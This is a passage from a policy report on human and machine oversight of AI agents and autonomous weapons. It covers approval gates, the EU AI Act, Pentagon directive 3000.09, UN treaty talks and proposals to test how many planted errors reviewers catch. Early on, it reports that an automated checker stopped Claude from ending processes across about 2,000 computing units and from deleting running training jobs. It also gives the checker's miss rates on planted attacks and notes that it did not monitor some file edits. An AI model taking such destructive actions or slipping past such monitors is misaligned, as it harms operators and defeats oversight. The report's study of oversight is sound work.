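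The reply about search engines is persuasive for people who supervise agents all day, but it matters less for an operator who sees one important request a year and whose main problem is lack of practice.

Both works recommend that companies give reviewers who cannot check the means to do so, and neither recommends removing those reviewers. If a rule required approval only where checking was possible, a company could save money by providing no independent evidence and then claiming that approval was pointless. To prevent this, the rule could bar the agent from acting whenever the reviewer had no way to check.

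Anthropic uses machine checks for routine actions and keeps human review for high-stakes changes to working systems. The company says its checker stopped Claude from ending processes across about 2,000 units of its computing system and from deleting AI training jobs that were still running. If the agent cannot make progress after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. This seems a good use of a person's attention, because a request that follows several blocked actions is probably more likely than usual to be harmful.

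Independent tests show why machine checks still need limits. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested Anthropic's checker on tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the extent of the agent's permission was not. The checker missed a significantly larger share of dangerous actions than the 17% Anthropic had reported, particularly because it did not monitor some file edits. In a separate test, the safety firm Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic improved the checker, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%, but in a set kept back for testing, it missed about 2% of the attacks it had previously caught.

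A machine checker can do little to test the facts behind an action, so machine checks are easiest to justify for actions that are common and easy to undo.

The remaining position is to forbid actions that nobody can verify in time. Software designers already forbid some actions because they are dangerous. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* gives blocking rules absolute priority, and Anthropic designed its checker never to approve certain actions, such as sending a user's secret data to outsiders. Users can still run such a command themselves or switch the checker off.

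The same principle could apply to nuclear weapons. A government could rule out launching missiles on a warning alone, so that leaders would never have to decide within minutes whether an alarm was real. The main objection is that an enemy could destroy the missiles before anyone confirmed the attack. That objection is weaker for a country whose submarines would survive and could retaliate later.

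Forbidding an action works only if not acting is tolerable. A company could forbid an agent to delete the only copy of its records, but a dam that can never open its spillway may collapse. If the operator can't check the water in time and waiting isn't safe, the dam's owner and the people downstream have to choose beforehand which mistake to risk. They might agree that the spillway will open at a certain reported level unless the camera shows otherwise, and that the owner will compensate the farmers if the report was false.

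## What do laws and military policies require of human oversight?

The European Union's AI Act and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons mainly require that trained people can understand a system and intervene, which a human on the loop can do. Neither generally requires a person to approve each action, and neither sets a minimum review time or a minimum catch rate.

### The EU's AI Act

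The EU AI Act's main oversight duties cover "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The classification depends mainly on a system's purpose, so an agent that helps run a dam would probably count as high-risk if the dam supplies water, but a coding agent usually wouldn't, even if it might delete someone's files. The Act does not apply to purely military systems.

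*Article 14*, in the European Commission's current text, binds providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems and put them on the market. They must design each system so that its overseers can understand its limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Stopping must leave the system in "a safe state", which may not exist at a dam during a flood. The monitoring covers anomalies in the system itself. A forged water level might cause none, because the software would be working correctly on false data. Another article requires systems to withstand faults and some kinds of tampering, but it does not give overseers an independent channel for checking the data.

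Article 14 of the EU AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. It requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness may not help much, since a language model's bad advice misled even physicians who had taken a course on AI.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. If deployers have reason to think a system presents a risk, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also keep its automatic logs for at least six months. An investigator could use the logs to reconstruct what an agent did, but probably not to tell whether the overseer had checked anything.

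Deployers who control a system's input data must ensure that the data are "relevant and sufficiently representative". That wording suits problems such as a hiring tool whose data include too few applicants of one kind. But relevant data can still be wrong, as when a stuck sensor at a dam sends incorrect readings for the right reservoir.

The Act does require approval before action in one case, when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Separate confirmation discourages the two from relying on each other, but both may have to judge the same blurred picture. The requirement doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law, and these are among the uses where a false match could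 do the most harm.

None of these duties applies yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 delayed the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives a start date of 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Technical standards could fill some of the gaps before then, for example by specifying how to test whether oversight works.

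### American military policy

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023, requires the US military's autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The US government told UN delegates in 2018 that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that human judgment does not require manual control. A commander who launches a weapon within set limits can therefore comply even if nobody approves the individual target.

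The directive is more specific about machines than about people. Testers must check that weapons work against an enemy who is trying to defeat them. If a weapon can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request the operator's input. A semi-autonomous weapon that loses its communications link may not choose new targets by itself. This last rule covers missing information, but the directive sets no standard for how well an operator must detect false information.

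In a June letter to Congress, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and two allied groups treated the directive as current policy. They objected that "appropriate" is undefined and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. They want a law requiring an operator to approve each target, with enough time and information to exercise real judgment, but they do not say how much would be enough.

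The directive also covers only weapons, not targeting software such as Maven, whose recommendations people act on. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* that Maven and a related data platform had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets in Iran and had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He said the department had also deployed more than 60,000 AI agents, some of which give guidance on the law of armed conflict. Stanley gives many figures for speed and scale but none for errors caught.

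In May and June 2026, senators introduced several bills on military AI before work on the annual defence policy bill. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares them. Some would apply to more than weapons. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, for example, covers the operational use of military AI in general and would require additional human review of uncertain or anomalous outputs. That would help with a garbled record, but not with a convincing forgery or an old file that looks normal.

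Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill comes closest to setting a performance standard. It would require the Pentagon to show that AI systems used in applying force make errors no more often than trained human operators. Some systems would have difficulty meeting this standard. In early trials, Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. But the standard doesn't measure how well people review a system's output. In the face-matching experiment described earlier, people with an accurate aid did much worse than the aid alone, so a system could pass the test while the people using it made many mistakes.

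Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require tests in realistic settings with civilians present, and would have operators assess whether outputs comply with the law. A bill from Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton would make the Pentagon study how AI affects the skills and performance of the people who use it. That study could provide evidence for a standard, though the bill would not set one.

Just Security points out that the bills do not specify how much time, information and independence an operator needs. At a hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If targeting takes seconds, the reviewer can only check evidence that someone or something has already assembled.

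### International rules

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement created no legal duty and no means of verification. It also covers only the decision to launch, so either country could honour it while using AI to interpret the satellite and radar data that its leader relied on. The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 arose in the systems that supplied information, though humans controlled the decision to launch throughout. In a 2022 policy document, the United States had gone further, promising to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as carrying it out.

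UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. The *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft from the convention's expert group, the GGE on LAWS, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states should limit a weapon's targets, its area and duration of operation, and the number of attacks it can make, and ensure that someone can deactivate it in time. They should also test it in realistic simulations and reduce automation bias "as much as possible". The draft mentions bias in data sets but not false or outdated targeting data, and it sets no minimum review time or standard for operator performance.

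The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. There seemed to be wide support for going further. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, describes a proposal to negotiate a draft protocol in 2027 and 2028. He also reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on 29 October, and he treats the vote as evidence of support for international controls.

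The convention's members met in Geneva in November but did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Decisions require consensus, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked it. Instead, the experts have until the end of 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument, and states will decide later whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The draft is not currently binding, but the existing laws of war still apply, including the duty to take feasible precautions to protect civilians.

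### A framework for AI agents

Singapore's voluntary framework for AI agents, which IMDA published in 2026, deals more directly with approval gates than any of these rules. It advises organisations to decide which actions need approval, particularly serious or irreversible ones, to train reviewers to recognise common failures, and to audit whether oversight still works. It doesn't specify what share of failures reviewers should catch for an audit to judge oversight acceptable.

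The table compares it with the other rules and with a checklist that EDPS has written for EU institutions.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What the human must be able to do | Time to review | Quality of information | Reviewer's measured performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Understand, override and stop the system | No minimum | Relevant, representative inputs | No standard |
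| Directive 3000.09 | US military | Exercise "appropriate" judgment over force | No minimum | Limits when communications fail | No standard |
| US-China statement, 2024 | Nobody legally | Control the nuclear launch decision | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| UN draft, December 2025 | Nobody yet | Exercise "context-appropriate" judgement and control | No minimum | Reduce bias in data sets | No standard |
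| Singapore's framework | Nobody; voluntary | Approve significant actions | Refuse by default if nobody answers | Short requests with a risk or confidence score | Audits, with no set standard |
| EDPS checklist | Nobody; voluntary | Suspend the system or disregard its output | Realistic time and a workload limit | Confidence scores and reasons | Accuracy and speed on planted anomalies |

### Approval as a way out of the rules

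Adding a human can reduce an organisation's legal duties even if that person checks very little. The UN draft covers weapons that identify, select and engage targets "without intervention by a human operator". A weapon appears to fall outside this description if a person approves each target, however quickly. A government could therefore avoid the draft's limits on area, duration and targets by adding an approval button. The draft allows states to change the description before they adopt anything.

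European data protection law has a similar weakness. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions with serious effects on people if they rest "solely" on automated processing. Regulators have said that token human involvement doesn't exempt a decision, and in 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit agency's score could itself be an automated decision if lenders relied on it heavily. Even so, someone has to prove that the human merely accepted the automated result.

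The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) cites HART, software that police in Durham, England, began using in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decisions about custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the rating. The EDPS suggests that organisations should presume a system is automated if its operators rely heavily on its recommendations, and oversee it accordingly. Organisations would then gain much less from having a person review decisions in name only.

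### Three criticisms of oversight duties

Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks requiring human oversight can make matters worse. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and compared their assumptions with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable. When critics object to an inaccurate algorithm, an agency can reply that a person makes the final decision. If the algorithm later does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

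Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the plan. Without that evidence, the agency could not cite human oversight as a reason to use the algorithm.

The experiments described in this report support the first part of Green's argument, although reviewers sometimes do well when they can see the danger and have time to look. His claim that oversight rules make flawed systems more acceptable is harder to test, because governments might adopt the same systems without such rules. The gaps in the UN draft and in data protection law somewhat support this claim, since both give organisations a legal reason to add a reviewer who may accomplish little.

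That reviewer can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish termed a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame when a system fails and so protects the technology, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver. Her examples include two accidents in which instruments misled the operators. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open, but a light suggested that it had closed because the control system had sent the command to close it. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the confused pilots stalled the aircraft. Public accounts of both accidents emphasised human error.

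The operators made mistakes in both cases, so Elish's argument doesn't fully excuse them. But a law that requires only a competent person with authority would have done little to prevent either accident. The operators at Three Mile Island were licensed and had control over the plant, but they needed a light that showed the valve's actual position.

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who are law professors, argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers often add a person without deciding what that person is for. They distinguish nine roles:

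- correcting errors
- providing a backup when the system fails
- justifying decisions
- protecting the dignity of the people affected
- taking responsibility
- standing in for human values, or for the appearance of human control
- slowing the process down
- preserving a human job
- helping people to deal with the system

Human overseers' different roles need different people and conditions. Someone who corrects errors needs evidence and time, while someone who explains a decision to an angry farmer needs patience and the authority to change it. Someone whose role is to slow decisions down will frustrate an employer who judges them by speed. Crootof and colleagues, quoted by the EDPS, warn that combining people and machines can "all too easily foster the worst of both worlds".

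The pilots' role in the Boeing 737 MAX is an example of bad design. According to the EDPS, Boeing expected pilots to handle whatever its automatic stabiliser system could not. The pilots had too little information and training, and two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after a faulty sensor triggered the system in each. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to such a failure within about four seconds, but congressional investigators later found that one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012.

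### What a weak reviewer may still be good for

Defenders of human oversight can accept much of this and still think the duty is worthwhile, because correcting errors is only one of its purposes.

The most common defence of human approval is accountability. Under the UN draft, responsibility for weapons cannot pass to machines, and a named decision-maker makes it easier to establish who knew what. But the law can hold a commander or a company responsible for an AI system without requiring anyone to approve its individual actions. A company would probably have more reason to prevent mistakes if it were liable for what its agents did than if it could blame a reviewer. Reviewers add most to accountability when they can refuse an action and explain why, and when the organisation is still responsible for the conditions under which they review actions.

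Contestability, the ability of affected people to challenge a decision, seems a stronger reply. European data protection law gives people the right to have a human reconsider certain automated decisions and to give their view. This can improve accuracy as well as fairness, because the person affected often has evidence that the system lacks. For example, a benefits applicant may know that an income record is out of date. If the dam's owner had to warn farmers before opening the spillway, one of them might phone to say that the river looked normal. A right to challenge the decision only after the flood would bring the farmers compensation but would not save their crops, and such a right would not help someone killed in an airstrike.

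Delay can also prevent harm even if the reviewer contributes nothing else. Waiting would probably have saved the British Tornado in 2003. A rule could achieve the same delay more simply by making the software wait for a fixed period. A reviewer is more useful than a timer only if they use the time to look for evidence or can shorten the wait in a real emergency. Armed forces that advertise how quickly they can strike are unlikely to accept a delay unless a law specifies it.

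### A duty to show that oversight works

Lawmakers could require organisations to measure their reviewers' performance as well as appoint them. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes many of the measures such a law would need. It suggests that EU institutions track error detection rates, regularly insert simulated anomalies where this is safe, and record how accurately and quickly operators respond. It also recommends limiting the workload for each shift, testing operators' decisions without the system, and having more than one person independently review serious decisions. EDPS presents the checklist as a self-assessment tool, so an institution that scores badly faces no penalty.

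A binding version would have to specify which test requests to plant. Harmful requests with an obvious fault would show whether reviewers read what they approve. Requests that look sound but rest on a stale or forged reading would show whether they verify the facts. The tests would also have to include genuine emergencies and sound requests, to measure how often reviewers wrongly refuse. Reviewers would have to work to their usual deadlines with only their usual sources.

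A small number of tests can be informative. Suppose the law required reviewers to catch at least 80% of errors. If they caught 45 of 50 planted errors, an organisation could be 95% confident that they met the standard for errors of that kind. But if it kept planted errors realistically rare, at one request in 100, it would need 5,000 requests, which would take a reviewer who saw 20 a day 250 working days. Planting errors in one request in ten would take 25 days, but people look harder when targets are common, so the test would probably overstate the catch rate. A regulator could reduce this problem by pooling results from several reviewers and requiring the same rate of planted errors everywhere.

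The right standard would depend on the use, since failing to catch a wrong lunch booking does less harm than failing to catch a wrong target. Slotkin's bill would let machines be judged against trained operators' error rates, and a law could similarly compare the harm done by an agent with a reviewer to the harm done by the agent alone. If the reviewer didn't reduce the harm, the organisation would have to provide better evidence or more time, or restrict what the agent could do, rather than just replace the reviewer. The EDPS's checklist similarly asks for failures to lead to a review of the whole system and not to "scapegoating".

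Armed forces would object that publishing catch rates could help an enemy find their weakest checks. They could report the figures confidentially to an inspector or a congressional committee, as they do with other sensitive test results. The dam's operators might see only one serious request a year, so they would have to take the test in a simulator. Within the simulation, some floods should be real and others forged, and fog should sometimes block the camera's view.
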